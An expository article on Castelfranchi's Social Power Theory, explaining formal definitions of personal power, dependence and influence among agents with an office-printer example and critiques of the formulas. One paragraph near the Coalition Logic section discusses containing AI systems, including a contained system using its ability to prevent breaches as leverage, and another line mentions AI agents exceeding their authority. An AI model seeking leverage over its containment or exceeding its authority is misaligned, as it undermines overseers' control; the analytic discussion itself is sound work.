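# Social Power Theory: personal powers, dependence among agents, and AI that acts for or against others

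## What is Social Power Theory, and why was it proposed?

Social Power Theory is an account of power among agents, meaning people, computer programs, or anything else that has goals and acts on them. The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi and his colleagues at the Institute of Psychology of Italy's National Research Council, in Rome, developed most of it from 1990 on. They begin with what a single agent can do for itself, then explain how one agent gains power over another. When one agent wants something it cannot get alone and another can provide it, the second gains power over the first.

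The theory is as much a part of artificial intelligence as of social science, because its authors wanted definitions precise enough for a program to reason with. In *Sociological Agents for Effective Social Action*, d'Inverno and Luck use the name "Social Power Theory" and describe social dependence networks as the theory's computational counterpart. These networks record which agents need which others, and for what.

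### Agents, goals and plans

A goal is a state of the world that an agent wants. An action is something an agent can do, a resource is something an action requires, and a plan is a sequence of actions, with their resources, that leads to a goal. *On Social Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sichman and Demazeau, 2001) gives the example of an agent that has the goal of going home, is able to drive, controls a car, and has a one-step plan to drive that car. Without the car, the agent would still have its goal, skill and plan, but it could not get home.

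The distinction between actions and resources affects what one agent has to ask of another. Someone who needs an English word translated into Portuguese can ask a bilingual colleague to translate it or to lend a dictionary. Only the translation interrupts her work, so Sichman and Demazeau treat the need for another agent's action separately from the need for another agent's resource.

An agent's beliefs are what it takes to be true about the world, itself and other agents, and they can be wrong. For example, an agent that learns that a woman was born in Brazil may infer that she speaks Portuguese, and be mistaken because she left the country at age one. In a program, a belief is stored information that the program uses to reason, and a goal is a state that it makes plans to reach. The literature uses the same terms for people and software.

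Many AI researchers combine these pieces in the belief-desire-intention model, which owes much to the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on intention in the 1980s. An agent's beliefs describe its situation, its desires are the states it would like to bring about, and its intentions are the desires it has committed to and now plans for. For example, someone who wants to get a coffee and catch the early train, but believes there is time for only one, commits to catching the train and stops considering the coffee.

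This model describes what happens inside a single agent. *A Framework for Norm-based Inter-Agent Dependence* argues that systems of this type ignore the relations among agents that might reasonably influence what each of them chooses to do. Social Power Theory keeps the model and adds those relations, so an agent also has beliefs about what each agent can do and which others it needs.

The word "autonomous" causes trouble in this literature because writers use it in different senses. Castelfranchi (2011), in slides for a conference talk, treats autonomy as relative to another agent, a context and a goal, and says that its fullest form is having goals of one's own. Sichman and Demazeau use the word to mean self-sufficiency. An agent whose goals are all its own, but who needs someone else to achieve nearly every one of them, is autonomous in Castelfranchi's full sense and far from self-sufficient.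 Most people are in that position, and the theory was made to address it.

### The objection to assumed cooperation

In the title of his 1990 paper, Castelfranchi called social power "a point missed" in multi-agent systems (where several programs act in a shared environment), distributed AI (where several programs divide up a problem), and human-computer interaction. Researchers in distributed AI typically asked how to split a joint task among programs and keep them from interfering with each other. According to d'Inverno and Luck, Castelfranchi and his colleague Rosaria Conte objected that researchers asked such questions only after assuming a collective problem or goal. That assumption skips the harder question of why an agent with its own goals would take part at all.

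Miceli and Cesta, members of the Rome group, make the same objection in *Strategic Social Planning* (1993). They refuse to assume benevolence or common goals, and they reject what they call the dominant view in AI, which explains social behaviour by an overlap among the agents' mental attitudes. In their approach, an agent turns to others because it has a problem it cannot solve alone.

Suppose the e-mail server in a research centre is down. John wants to send a message but cannot restart the server, while Carol can. If John knows that Carol needs her e-mail too, he can wait for her to restart it. If her job or some norm obliges her to help, he can rely on that obligation. Otherwise, he can look for something that Carol needs and he can supply, such as help with ancient Greek, and propose an exchange. In a system that assumes benevolence, John needs none of this reasoning, because Carol will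 help if he asks.

Sichman and Demazeau reduce the theory to two problems. The "sociality problem" is why an autonomous agent interacts with others, and the answer is dependence, because other agents can help or hinder it in reaching its goals. The "adoption problem" is how an agent gets others to adopt its goal as their own, and the answer is power.

The theory still allows for agents that help without expecting anything in return. *Multiagent Benevolence as a Societal Norm* credits Castelfranchi with classifying the motives for adopting another agent's goal, including benevolent, instrumental and cooperative ones. A benevolent agent adopts the goal without seeking any advantage. An instrumental agent does so for its own benefit, as a farmer feeds chickens to have more to eat. A cooperative agent adopts the goal because it already has the same goal. An agent therefore needs grounds to expect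 benevolence from another, whereas benevolence was an assumption of earlier models.

Castelfranchi and Conte (1992), in *Emergent Functionality Among Intelligent Systems*, also attack AI researchers' "hypercognitive" view of agents. On that view, agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs, know what other agents believe and want, and have only the social relations they represent in their minds. Their counterexample, adapted from earlier work, involves two people who need each other without knowing it. The two, who know nothing of each other, arrive at an art gallery, each intending to destroy the same picture. While a guard is busy stopping one of them, the other tears the canvas.

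They then change the story so that a third person, who owns other works by the same painter and wants their value to rise, plans the whole affair. Perhaps neither vandal knows that she or the other vandal exists. The plan is now in her mind, but not in the minds of the people who carry it out.

If relations like these are real, it must be possible to define them by what agents want and what they can do, whether or not anyone has noticed them. Beliefs still matter a great deal, because an agent that has not noticed that it needs another will not ask for help. But beliefs help explain what agents do about the relation, which can exist without them.

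The objection is too sweeping as a verdict on the whole field. Castelfranchi and Conte list models in which programs trade in something like a market, as well as 1988 work by Jeffrey Rosenschein and Michael Genesereth on deals among rational agents. Agents that strike deals do not start from one shared goal. The objection fits research on joint plans and teamwork much better. Still, Castelfranchi and Conte point out that many of the models they list gave the agents no representation of their mutual dependence. The field already had self-interested agents, and the Rome group added an explanation of which agents have a reason to deal with which others, and over what.

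### From 1990 to 2015

Castelfranchi and Conte cite the 1990 paper as preliminary work on dependence, power and shared interests. In *Dependence Relations among Autonomous Agents*, Castelfranchi, Miceli and Cesta (1992) offered what they called a first step towards a computational theory of dependence. They defined social and non-social dependence, sorted social dependence into patterns (one-way or two-way, with several parties or several goals), and showed how existing dependences can generate new ones. They also tied dependence to influence. If B depends on A, one can predict that B will want to influence A and that A has some power to influence B.

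A year later, Castelfranchi, Cesta and colleagues (1993) made a stronger claim in *Foundations for interaction*. They argued that any theory of how autonomous agents act together, including any account of why agents have social goals, presupposes a theory of their interdependence. They now treated dependence as the foundation for explaining social action, rather than as one important relation among several.

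In *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents*, Castelfranchi (1997) argued that one cannot get from individual to collective action without considering the social character of what individuals do. He also held that thinking, communication and agreement are not enough to model cooperation, because some of the structures that shape it exist before anyone thinks about them. His later paper in *ProtoSociology* (2003, sometimes dated 2002) covers power at the micro level, in the abilities and beliefs of single agents, and at the macro level, in the roles and institutions of a society.

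Carabelea, Boissier and Castelfranchi (2005) start from the problem that artificial agents cannot use the theory until somebody formalises it. In *Using Social Power to Enable Agents to Reason About Being Part of a Group*, they formally define a range of powers so that a program could work out what it would gain and lose by joining a group.

Castelfranchi (2015), in *Some Issues on Power Cognitive Foundation, Complex Dynamics, Social Functions*, returns to the question of how one agent's power creates power over others, and gives more attention to change over time. Agents acquire, transfer and accumulate power, and may eventually want it for its own sake. He concludes that the spontaneous trend is necessarily towards inequality. That is a strong claim, because accumulation widens the gap only if those who already have power gain more of it than those who have little, which will depend on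 the setting.

Many psychologists use "social power theory" for a different body of research, which descends from John French and Bertram Raven. In 1959 they sorted the means by which one person changes what another does or thinks into five "bases of power": reward, coercion, legitimacy, expertise, and the wish to identify with someone. Castelfranchi's group instead tries to derive one agent's power over another from goals and abilities. The two approaches overlap in places (somebody who can reward me has something I want), but neither is a version of the other. A paper's field doesn't indicate which approach it uses. For example, Pereira, Prada and Santos (2013) built a framework for artificial agents on the bases of power, which they treat as social forces that influence an agent's decisions.

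### Power to and power over

In ordinary speech, "power" can mean two things. "Power to" is an ability, such as being able to print a page, light a fire or speak Portuguese. "Power over" is a relation in which one agent can affect whether another reaches its goals. A hermit who can light a fire has the power to do so, but has no power over anyone because nobody else is around.

Castelfranchi's group treats an agent's own ability to reach a goal, called "personal power" below, as basic. Carabelea and colleagues adopt Castelfranchi's view that power is "not intrinsically social", so they define an agent's individual powers before introducing a second agent. The philosopher Marco Iorio (2008) follows a similar order in *Macht und Metamacht* ("Power and Meta-Power"). He separates a basic, non-sociological concept of power from social power, analyses the basic concept using action theory, and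 then uses the result to re-examine social power.

Starting with agents' abilities leads to questions we can settle, such as which of A's abilities B needs, for which goal, and whether anyone else has that ability. If we start with power over others and ask why B does what A wants, we can easily end up saying that A has power over B, which doesn't answer the question.

This is the order in which the concepts are defined, though, not the order in which people acquire their powers. People learn to read from teachers and buy printers with wages, so most personal powers come partly from other people. Castelfranchi allows for this in the 2015 essay, where he discusses how social power feeds back on personal power.

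The two kinds of power can also overlap. *Grounding Power on Actions and Mental Attitudes* defines influencing power as the capacity to shape another agent's preferences so that it will, or will not, intend a certain action. Its example is a politician who wants people to vote for him. His power over the electorate is also a power to do something, namely to get voters to intend to vote for him. It differs from the power to print because its result lies in other people's decisions.

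### The printer example

We can test the definitions on an office example that comes, with one addition, from Carabelea and colleagues. Agent A owns a printer, knows how to print and has permission to do so. Agent B wants a document printed but does not know how to do it. B can, however, negotiate in electronic markets. In the original example, A is the only agent able to print, so B depends on A, and A can use that dependence to get B to negotiate on its behalf.

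A third agent, C, later arrives with a second printer that it is able and allowed to use. A's printer still works as well as before, and A knows just as much about printing. But B can now turn to C instead, which weakens A's power over B, at least once B finds out that C is there.

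## What must be true for an agent to have a power of its own?

A's ability to print doesn't change when C arrives. It is a personal power, so we can define it without mentioning B or C. Carabelea and colleagues define personal power in four formulas, which start with the ability to act and then add permission, awareness and the freedom to decide.

### Being able to print

The first formula defines executional power, written `can_do`. It has four lines because an agent can have this power over a resource, an action, a plan or a goal. In a lightly simplified notation:

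```
can_do(X, r)  =  has(X, r)
can_do(X, a)  =  know_how(X, a) and, for every r that a needs, can_do(X, r)
can_do(X, pl) =  for every part of pl, can_do(X, part)
can_do(X, g)  =  there is a pl that achieves g, and can_do(X, pl)         (1)
```

An agent has executional power over a resource if it has the resource. Executional power over an action also requires know-how, and executional power over a plan requires executional power over everything in it. If the plan contains smaller goals, the agent needs a plan for each of them too.

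In this example, printing requires know-how and one resource, a printer. A has both, so A can print. A couldn't print without the printer or after forgetting how to use it, though a visitor to the office wouldn't notice that A had forgotten. Now suppose A wants a bound report. One plan is to print the pages and put them through a binding machine. Without a binding machine, A can't carry out the second step, but A can still reach the goal if stapling the pages would do.

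Carabelea and colleagues explain that the agent must have a plan or be able to obtain one, but the accompanying formula only requires that a plan exists. Suppose agent A has the tools and skills for every step of repairing a jammed printer, but has never thought of the repair and would never find it. A can fix the printer under the formula but not under the explanation, and the explanation seems right.

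A bigger problem is that the formula checks each part of a plan separately. Suppose A has one sheet of paper and wants to print an invoice and a contract on separate sheets. A has what it needs to print either one, so according to the formula, A can print both. But printing the invoice puts A in a new context, one without paper. Carabelea and colleagues stress that an agent can have a power in one context and lack it in another, yet they leave context out of the formulas to keep them simple, so the formulas can't account for the change.

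### Permission, awareness and the freedom to decide

The other three formulas build on the first. Here p is an action or a goal:

```
power_of(X, p)  =  can_do(X, p) and entitled_to(X, p)                      (2)
access_to(X, p) =  believes(X, power_of(X, p)) and can_commit_to(X, p)     (3)
power(X, p)     =  power_of(X, p) and access_to(X, p)                      (4)
```

An agent is entitled to an action if it has every permission that the action and its resources require. It is entitled to a goal if it has permission to pursue the goal and to do everything in at least one plan that achieves it. If the office manager bans private printing, A is still able to print its holiday itinerary, but by formula 2 it no longer has the "power of" printing it.

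Formula 2 goes wrong when there are several ways to reach a goal. Suppose A has a key to the director's office and could use the printer there, but the director forbids it. A also has permission to use the printer in the corridor, but that printer is broken. A satisfies both halves of the formula because it can carry out one plan and is permitted to carry out the other, yet it has no plan that meets both conditions. Requiring a single plan to meet both fixes the formula.

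Formula 3 adds access. Suppose the manager lifted the ban yesterday, but A has not read the message saying so. A has the skill, the printer and the permission, but it doesn't try to print because it believes printing is still banned. Once A reads the message, it has access to its power, and only its beliefs have changed.

Access also requires that the agent can commit to using the power, that is, form an intention to use it. Suppose A is a program that prints only when a scheduler calls it. A may have correct information about everything it can and may do, but it doesn't decide when to print. Carabelea and colleagues say such an agent lacks full power.

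Formula 4 defines full power as "power of" together with access. The definition has to repeat "power of" because the belief in formula 3 may be false. For example, an agent that is certain it can print and is ready to do so still has no power to print if the toner has run out.

### How reliable must an ability be?

These formulas give yes-or-no answers and don't allow for problems such as a jammed printer. Falcone and Castelfranchi allow for them in their 2022 paper, *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks*. They write power as Pow(Ag, τ, c, t), where Ag is the agent, τ (tau) is a task, c is the context and t is the time. A task is an action paired with the goal it serves. A can have the power to print a report on Monday and lack it on Tuesday, when the office has no electricity. One can also leave the action open if A has several ways to get the report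 onto paper and only that result matters.

To have the power, the agent must be likely to succeed. Falcone and Castelfranchi introduce a "degree of ability", the probability that the agent succeeds at the task in that context. An agent with the power has a degree of ability above a high threshold, σ (sigma). An agent without it has one below a lower threshold, ζ (zeta). If the degree of ability is between the two thresholds, we are uncertain whether the agent has the power.

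Suppose each page has a 1 per cent chance of jamming, independently of the others, and a single jam ruins the job. A's degree of ability to print n pages is then 0.99ⁿ, which is about 0.90 for ten pages, 0.61 for fifty and 0.13 for two hundred. With thresholds of 0.85 and 0.20, A meets the standard for ten pages, falls in the uncertain zone for fifty and lacks the power to print two hundred.

The example also shows that we have to work out the probability that the whole plan will succeed, not just attach probabilities to formula 1. A's degree of ability for any single page is 0.99, well above the threshold. If we reasoned one step at a time, we would conclude that A can print all two hundred pages, when it will probably fail.

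The 2022 equations contain a slip. Falcone and Castelfranchi define lack of power as the negation of power, so every agent either has a given power or lacks it. But if having the power requires a degree of ability above the upper threshold, and lacking it requires a degree below the lower one, no agent can be in between. A program that applied the equations literally would reach a contradiction over the fifty-page job. Treating "has the power" and "lacks the power" as two claims that can both be unsettled avoids the contradiction.

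The equations also don't determine how high the upper threshold should be. Someone printing a shopping list can accept a lower threshold than someone printing a visa form an hour before a flight.

### Why awareness counts

A high degree of ability is necessary but not sufficient for power in this version. Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that an agent must believe, at least to some degree, that it has a power before it can decide to pursue the goal. So an agent that doesn't know about its power doesn't "really" have it. An agent can therefore gain a power by finding out what it can already do, without learning a skill or acquiring a resource.

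One could object that someone who has never been in deep water may be able to float without knowing it. Carabelea and colleagues can accommodate both intuitions, since such a person has the "power of" floating but not full power. Falcone and Castelfranchi use one notion for both, which causes a problem when they define dependence. They define one agent's objective dependence on another by a lack of power, and say that it holds whatever the agents believe. But if awareness is part of power, someone who has forgotten the printer in her cupboard lacks the power to print, and her "objective" dependence on a neighbour with a printer is due to what she believes.

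Knowing that one has a power also differs from knowing how to use it. In *Grounding Power on Actions and Mental Attitudes*, Emiliano Lorini, Nicolas Troquard, Andreas Herzig and Jan Broersen give the example of a thief who must know the combination of a safe to have the power to open it. The thief can turn the dial to the right numbers, and he may well know that some combination opens the safe, but he doesn't know which one.

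They make the point precisely with an agent who stands in front of two doors. There is treasure behind one and nothing behind the other, and the agent knows this but can't tell which is which. It can open either door, so it correctly believes that there is something it can do to get the treasure. But there is no door of which it correctly believes "if I open this one, I will get the treasure". Lorini and his co-authors conclude that the agent doesn't have the power to get it. Their definition is:

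```
PowerOf(i, φ)  =  ◇ K_i Does_i φ
```

Here i is the agent and φ (phi) is the result. "Does_i φ" means that i brings about the result whatever the other agents do, "K_i" means that i correctly believes what follows, and the diamond means that what follows is true for some choice of actions open to the agents. So an agent has a power if it could choose an action and, in choosing it, correctly believe that it will bring about the result whatever the others do.

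If we swap the first two symbols, to get "K_i ◇ Does_i φ", the formula only requires the agent to believe correctly that some action of its own would work. The agent at the doors meets this weaker condition but not the original one.

Formula 3 has the weaker form because it requires only that the agent believes it has the power. Suppose A's printer has two unlabelled buttons, one that prints the document and one that deletes it. A can correctly believe that it is able to print even if it doesn't know which button to press. Whether A counts as having the power depends on whether "know-how" in formula 1 includes knowing the right button. Carabelea and colleagues don't define know-how in enough detail to settle this.

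Correct belief requires less than knowledge, as philosophers usually understand it, because it needs no good reason behind it. A thief who dreams the right combination and believes the dream therefore has the power to open the safe. That seems acceptable, since he would in fact open it.

Lorini and colleagues prove a stranger consequence, that an agent has a power exactly when it correctly believes it does. Nobody can have an unnoticed power in this sense, so describing abilities that agents have overlooked requires another term, such as "power of" in formula 2.

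The definition also covers only single actions. An agent with time to open both doors, one after the other, is certain to get the treasure, and a thief left alone with the safe for long enough could try every combination. A theory that includes plans should count these as powers, because the agent can find out what it needs to know while carrying out the plan.

### When another agent can interfere

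Suppose that C has no printer this time but stands next to the switch for the office's electricity. A has a printer, know-how and permission, knows this, and can decide to print. By formulas 1 to 4, A has full power to print. But if C cuts the electricity, A can't print anything. The formulas cover only what A has at the moment, not what others might do to stop A.

Coalition Logic, which Marc Pauly developed in the early 2000s, instead models power in settings where all agents choose their actions at the same time and their combined actions determine what happens. *A Logic of Inability* (Wang, 2026) gives the standard definition: a group can ensure a result if its members have a joint action that leads to the result no matter what everyone else does. The group may consist of one agent.

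In the office, A can print or not print, and C can leave the electricity on or cut it. A page comes out only if A prints and C leaves the electricity on, so A can't ensure a page alone, but A and C together can. A lacks the power in Lorini's sense too, since "Does" already means "whatever the others do". His group's definition is close to Coalition Logic's, but adds the condition that the agent must know which action will work.

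Whether A meets this standard depends heavily on which actions the model's builder gives the other agents. The standard sounds impossibly strict, since someone could always smash the printer, but that possibility counts against A only if it is on C's list of actions. The logic doesn't specify what belongs on that list.

A less strict alternative is to treat ability as a matter of degree, measured by A's chance of success. If C cuts the electricity at random on one day in fifty, that alone lowers A's chance only to 0.98, and it would be odd to deny that A can print. But suppose C reads A's documents first and cuts the electricity only when A is about to print a complaint about C. Even if the average is still one day in fifty, A has no power to print the complaint. An overall probability works well when the other agent is indifferent to what A is doing, but if that agent may be an opponent,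 we need to ask what A could achieve against the worst it might do, or at least estimate the probability separately for the documents it would want to stop.

### What agents cannot do

Logicians have said much more about what groups can ensure than about what they can't. Wang extends Coalition Logic with a symbol for inability, defined as the absence of the ability to ensure a result. The symbol adds no expressive power, because one can always write "not able" instead, but it makes the properties of inability easier to state.

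If A and C together can't print a page, neither of them can do it alone. But a group may be able to do something that none of its members can do alone. Wang proves this with a game that has the same structure as the printer and the switch, in which two agents have two actions each and only one combination succeeds.

Whether an agent has a power also depends on how we describe the goal. Suppose A can send a document to the office's print queue, and C decides whether it comes out on the second floor or the third. A can ensure that it comes out on one of the two floors, but can't ensure either floor in particular. Conversely, with one sheet of paper, A can ensure that the invoice prints and can ensure that the contract prints, but can't ensure that both do. Coalition Logic handles this second case correctly and formula 1 doesn't, because Coalition Logic evaluates the outcome of the agent's whole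 choice.

Even when one agent can't ensure a result, the others may be unable to prevent it. Wang shows this with the game of matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails at the same time. The first player can't ensure that the coins match, because the second might choose the other side. But the second can't prevent a match either, because the first might choose the same side.

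Wang (2026) extends this in *Beyond Ability* by classifying agents according to whether they can ensure a result and whether they can ensure the opposite. Each of the four resulting categories has a counterpart in the office.

| Category | Can ensure that the page comes out | Can ensure that it doesn't | Office case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control | Yes | Yes | A, if its printer runs on a battery and C has only the switch |
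| Positive determination | Yes | No | A, if C has a second working printer and a copy of the document |
| Adverse determination | No | Yes | A, if C can cut the electricity |
| Full inability | No | No | C, if A's printer runs on a battery |

When C can cut the electricity, A and C fall into the same category, because each can stop the page from coming out and neither can guarantee that it does. This usefully corrects the idea that A has all the power because it owns the printer, but it also hides a difference between them. A has a printer and knows how to use it, while C has only a switch, so A could print if C went home, but C could not print if A did. Formula 1 records that difference, but Coalition Logic, applied to this one situation, doesn't.

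Wang acknowledges a related limit in *A Logic of Inability*. The logic doesn't distinguish among inabilities caused by missing knowledge, missing resources and an institution's prohibition. Anyone who wants to help A print needs to know the cause, because paper won't help an agent that has forgotten how to use the printer.

Wang also applies the four categories to the containment of AI systems, and suggests that a secure container may need to leave a system fully unable to determine critical safety variables. Wang says it isn't enough that the system can't force a breach, because it might still be able to guarantee that no breach occurs and use that as leverage. But if nobody can breach a container, then no breach occurs whatever the system does, so the system counts as able to ensure that there is none, and the container fails Wang's requirement. A system is fully unable in Wang's sense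 only if, whatever it does, other agents have some way to cause a breach.

### Does permission belong in the definition?

A thief who has learned a safe's combination can open it, but by formula 2 he doesn't have the "power of" opening it, because he has no permission. Neither Falcone and Castelfranchi nor Lorini and colleagues include permission in their definitions, so both would say that he has the power, which is surely what the safe's owner needs to know.

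Carabelea and colleagues instead had in mind an agent deciding whether to join a group with rules, which needs to know what it could do without breaking the rules. Permission also gives agents another reason to need one another, since an agent with every skill and resource may still need somebody to authorise it.

How permission affects an agent's power depends on how the rule works. If a print server rejects every job from a user without an account, printing requires an account, and we could list it among the resources in formula 1. If the rule is only a notice on the wall, A can ignore it and print, though A may be reprimanded. Some actions exist only because of rules. Anyone can sign a contract, but only someone with authority can commit a company by signing it, so authority is part of the ability. Authority isn't quite the same as permission, though, because a manager whose boss has told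 her not to sign may still bind the company if she does.

Legal theorists have a version of this dispute. Roversi writes in *Facets of Power* that normative power is commonly separated from causal power, and that the dominant view assigns law to the normative side. He argues that a rigid separation distorts our understanding of institutions, because institutions intertwine the two. A court's order, for example, matters partly because officials will enforce it.

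That is a good reason for a theory of power to cover both permission and ability, but it doesn't require us to merge them into one condition, as formula 2 does. Once they are merged, "A lacks the power" could mean that A is unable to print or that it would break a rule by printing. An agent that intends to follow the rules can treat the two cases alike when planning its own actions, but someone who has to predict what others will do must distinguish them, for example when guarding a safe or deciding how much access to give an AI agent that may exceed its authority. It is better to record executional power and entitlement separately and combine them only when the purpose requires it.

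## How do another agent's goals turn a capability into power over that agent?

A's ability to print gives it no power over B while B has nothing to print. Suppose B then writes a report and wants it on paper by noon, but doesn't know how to print. A can now affect whether B reaches its goal, even though A has the same printer and skill as before and only B's goals have changed.

Boella, van der Torre and Sauro (2004), in *Power and dependence relations in groups of agents*, build a formal model of group behaviour on this idea. They define power and dependence from the goals and skills of single agents, and treat social and organisational structures as emerging from a collection of individuals. In such a model, A's power over B can be derived from the facts that A can print, B can't, and B wants a page printed.

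A can lose its position just as easily. If B decides to e-mail the report instead, or learns to print and buys a printer, A has no more power over B than it had at the start. C's arrival also weakens A's position, since it gives B an alternative. Falcone and Castelfranchi call networks of dependence very dynamic and unpredictable because agents change their goals, gain or lose skills and resources, arrive and leave, and find out about one another.

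### Objective dependence and its patterns

In Falcone and Castelfranchi's definition, one agent objectively depends on another for a task if, in a given context and at a given time, the first lacks the power to carry out the task and the second has it. This dependence holds whatever either agent believes.

Their verbal definition of dependence also covers an agent that has what it needs but would find it less convenient to use. Suppose B could print its report at a copy shop across town. B may well prefer to ask A, and A may get something in return for saving B the trip. But B can refuse any terms worse than the trip, which it couldn't do if A were its only way to print the report. It is clearer to say that B depends on A only when B can't reach the goal alone, and to treat convenience as a separate advantage.

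They also conflate ability and willingness in their account of the helper. In their version, an agent has the power to bring about a result only if that result is at least potentially a goal of its own. So they allow that somebody might judge A to lack the power to print B's report merely because A doesn't have that goal. But if A has a printer and no interest in B's report, B needs A just as much as if A were interested, and B's problem is how to give A an interest.

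When several agents could help B, each one's power over B depends on how their contributions combine. With C's printer in the office, B needs either A or C ("OR-dependence"). If C leaves, and B's report also requires an official stamp that only D has, B needs both A and D ("AND-dependence"), and either of them can stop B from finishing the report. If C comes back, B needs D and one of the two printer owners. D then has more power over B than A or C does, even though stamping takes less skill than printing.

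Dependence can also run both ways. Sichman and Demazeau (1995), in *Exploiting Social Reasoning to Deal with Agency Level Inconsistency*, give the example of a PhD student who wants to enrol at a university and can fill in the forms but needs the supervisor's signature. If the supervisor also wants the student enrolled, because the research team needs the help, they need each other for the same goal. This is mutual dependence. In reciprocal dependence the goals differ, as when B needs A to print a report and A needs B to negotiate a purchase.

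These two patterns give the agents different reasons to keep their side of a bargain. Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that letting down a partner in mutual dependence is self-defeating, because both agents have the same goal. In reciprocal dependence, neither agent has a stake in the other's goal, so once B has negotiated the purchase, A gains nothing more by printing B's report. Even in mutual dependence, though, an agent can want the shared goal and still find its own part too burdensome.

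### When beliefs and dependence come apart

B decides what to do on the basis of its beliefs about whom it needs, and these can be wrong. This gives four combinations.

| Does B depend on A? | Does B believe so? | What B does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Asks A to print the report, perhaps offering something in return |
| Yes | No | Tries to print and fails, or gives up because it knows of no helper |
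| No | Yes | Asks A needlessly if B can print, or in vain if A can't |
| No | No | Prints the report itself, or looks for somebody other than A |

Falcone and Castelfranchi trace each kind of mistake to false beliefs about power. B overlooks its dependence on A if it thinks it has a power that it lacks, thinks A lacks a power that A has, or both. B imagines a dependence if it underrates its own power, overrates A's, or both.

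One agent's dependence on another can go unnoticed indefinitely. Sichman and Demazeau worked through the pairs of conclusions that two agents could reach about their need for each other, assuming that both had the same plans and knew it. In some pairs, one agent doesn't know that the other can perform the action it needs, while the other can reach the goal alone. The first agent doesn't ask for help because it knows of nobody to ask, and the second has no need to start a conversation. Sichman and Demazeau conclude that the second agent has social power over the first, and that possibly neither will ever detect it. In the office, B may think A's printer is a scanner, while A prints its own documents.

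An agent who wrongly believes that another can help tends to find out sooner, because the belief leads to a request. In another of their examples, Mike wants to translate a book from French into Portuguese. He can translate it into English, and he believes that Aldo can translate the English into Portuguese. Mike proposes that they share the work. Aldo replies that he would like to help but doesn't speak Portuguese, which gives Mike a reason to correct his belief. Mike would have had less reason to accept the same claim from John, because Aldo knows his own abilities better than John does, and John may want to translate the book himself and keep others from doing it first.

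Asking for help that one doesn't need is harder to notice. If B can print but doesn't know it, A prints the report for B, and nothing shows B that it could have printed the report itself. If A knows that B can print, A has a reason not to tell B.

A's beliefs matter as well. Falcone and Castelfranchi write that a disagreement between the two agents about B's dependence can be "completely insignificant", because B's success depends on what B believes and whether it is true. That is right if A prints for anyone who asks, but if A wants something in return, it helps A to know that B needs the page. A can be wrong about this, because in their model an agent knows its own goals but may misjudge those of others. For example, A may demand an afternoon of negotiation in return for printing because it thinks B still wants the report on paper, when B sent it by e-mail an hour ago.

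### Writing dependence as a formula

Grossi and Turrini (2010), in *Dependence Theory via Game Theory*, describe the theory as "still lacking thorough formal foundations". The formulas that Carabelea and colleagues published five years earlier show some of the difficulties. Having defined what an agent can do by itself, they define dependence for an agent that lacks an ability and for one that lacks permission:

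```
depends_on(X, Y, g)  =  for every pl that achieves g, there is a part of pl
                        that X cannot do and Y can do                       (5)
depends_on(X, Y, g)  =  if not entitled_to(X, g),
                        then can_empower(Y, X, g)                           (6)
```

As before, g is a goal and pl is a plan. By formula 5, B depends on A for a printed report if every plan for getting one has a part that A can do and B can't. In formula 6, "empowering" an agent means giving it permission.

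Formula 5 has a strange result when no plan achieves the goal. Suppose B wants a copy of tomorrow's newspaper today. No plan can get B a copy, so no plan can fail the formula's test, and in logic a claim about "every such plan" is true when none exist. By this formula, B therefore depends on A for the newspaper, and on every other agent as well, although none of them can provide it.

The formula also leaves out B's goals. If B decides it doesn't want the report on paper after all, B still can't print and A still can, so formula 5 still holds. Carabelea and colleagues bring in the goal later, when they define influence. But their definition of dependence applies even to pages B doesn't want, so it omits B's goal, which is where the derivation began.

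C's arrival causes a further problem, because whether B depends on A or C varies with how we write down the plans. If there is one plan, "print the report", then A and C can each carry it out, and B depends on both. But suppose there are two plans, one for each printer, and neither owner can use the other's machine. By formula 5, B depends on A only if A can help with every plan, and A can't help with the plan that uses C's printer. So B doesn't depend on A, and by the same reasoning it doesn't depend on C, even though B can't print its report and either of them could print it for B.

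Sichman and Demazeau avoid these problems in their 2001 definition. To depend on another, an agent must have the goal and at least one plan for it, and must be unable to carry out any such plan alone. The other agent need only be able to perform a missing action in one of the plans. An agent that has a goal but no plan falls into a separate category and doesn't count as dependent.

That last choice is too strict if we look only at the agent's own plans. Somebody who has no idea how text gets onto paper may need another agent precisely because the other has a plan. Sichman and Demazeau's notation allows the plans to come from another agent, so we can count any plan that somebody in the office knows. We can also borrow their idea of a feasible plan, one for which some agent in the society can perform each action. A repaired version of formula 5 is then:

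```
depends_on(X, Y, g)  =  goal(X, g) and not can_do(X, g) and there is
                        a feasible pl that achieves g, with a part
                        that X cannot do and Y can do                      (5*)
```

Under this version, nobody depends on anyone for tomorrow's newspaper, because no feasible plan leads to it. B stops depending on A when B drops the goal. When C arrives, B depends on both A and C, however we write the plans.

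But the repaired formula only identifies the agents who could help B. It doesn't distinguish between B needing either A or C and B needing both A and D. We can call an agent indispensable to B if B has no feasible plan without it. A is indispensable until C arrives, and merely useful afterwards. If the report also needs a stamp from D and C is away, A and D are both indispensable.

This is close to a veto player, someone whose agreement is necessary for a result. *Evaluating Power of Agents from Dependence Relations in Boolean Games* compares several notions of dependence, including one based on veto players, against a list of conditions that any such notion should satisfy. It uses Boolean games, in which each agent controls some true-or-false variables and wants a certain combination of values to result. Both notions are useful, since B wants to know everyone who could help, while A wants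 to know whether B can manage without A.

Formula 6 has a simpler fault. Suppose B knows how to use a printer but needs the manager's permission. While B lacks permission and the manager can grant it, B depends on the manager by formula 6, which is correct. Once the manager grants permission, B is entitled to print, so the "if" part of the formula is false. Logicians count a conditional with a false "if" part as true, so the formula now holds for every possible Y. By formula 6, B therefore depends on everyone, even the cleaner, for permission it already has.

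Carabelea and colleagues introduce the formula as covering agents that lack permission, so a human reader would probably never draw that conclusion. A program that applied the formula would. Replacing the conditional with "and" solves the problem:

```
depends_on(X, Y, g)  =  goal(X, g) and not entitled_to(X, g)
                        and can_empower(Y, X, g)                           (6*)
```

An agent then depends on another if either repaired formula holds. An agent that lacks both the skill and the permission may depend on two agents, for example on A for the printing and on the manager for the approval.

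### From dependence to influence

Carabelea and colleagues next define power over another agent, and then the power to influence what that agent does:

```
power_over(Y, X, g)  =  believes(X, depends_on(X, Y, g))                    (7)
infl_power(Y, X, p)  =  power_of(X, p) and there is a g such that
                        goal(X, g) and power_over(Y, X, g)                  (8)
```

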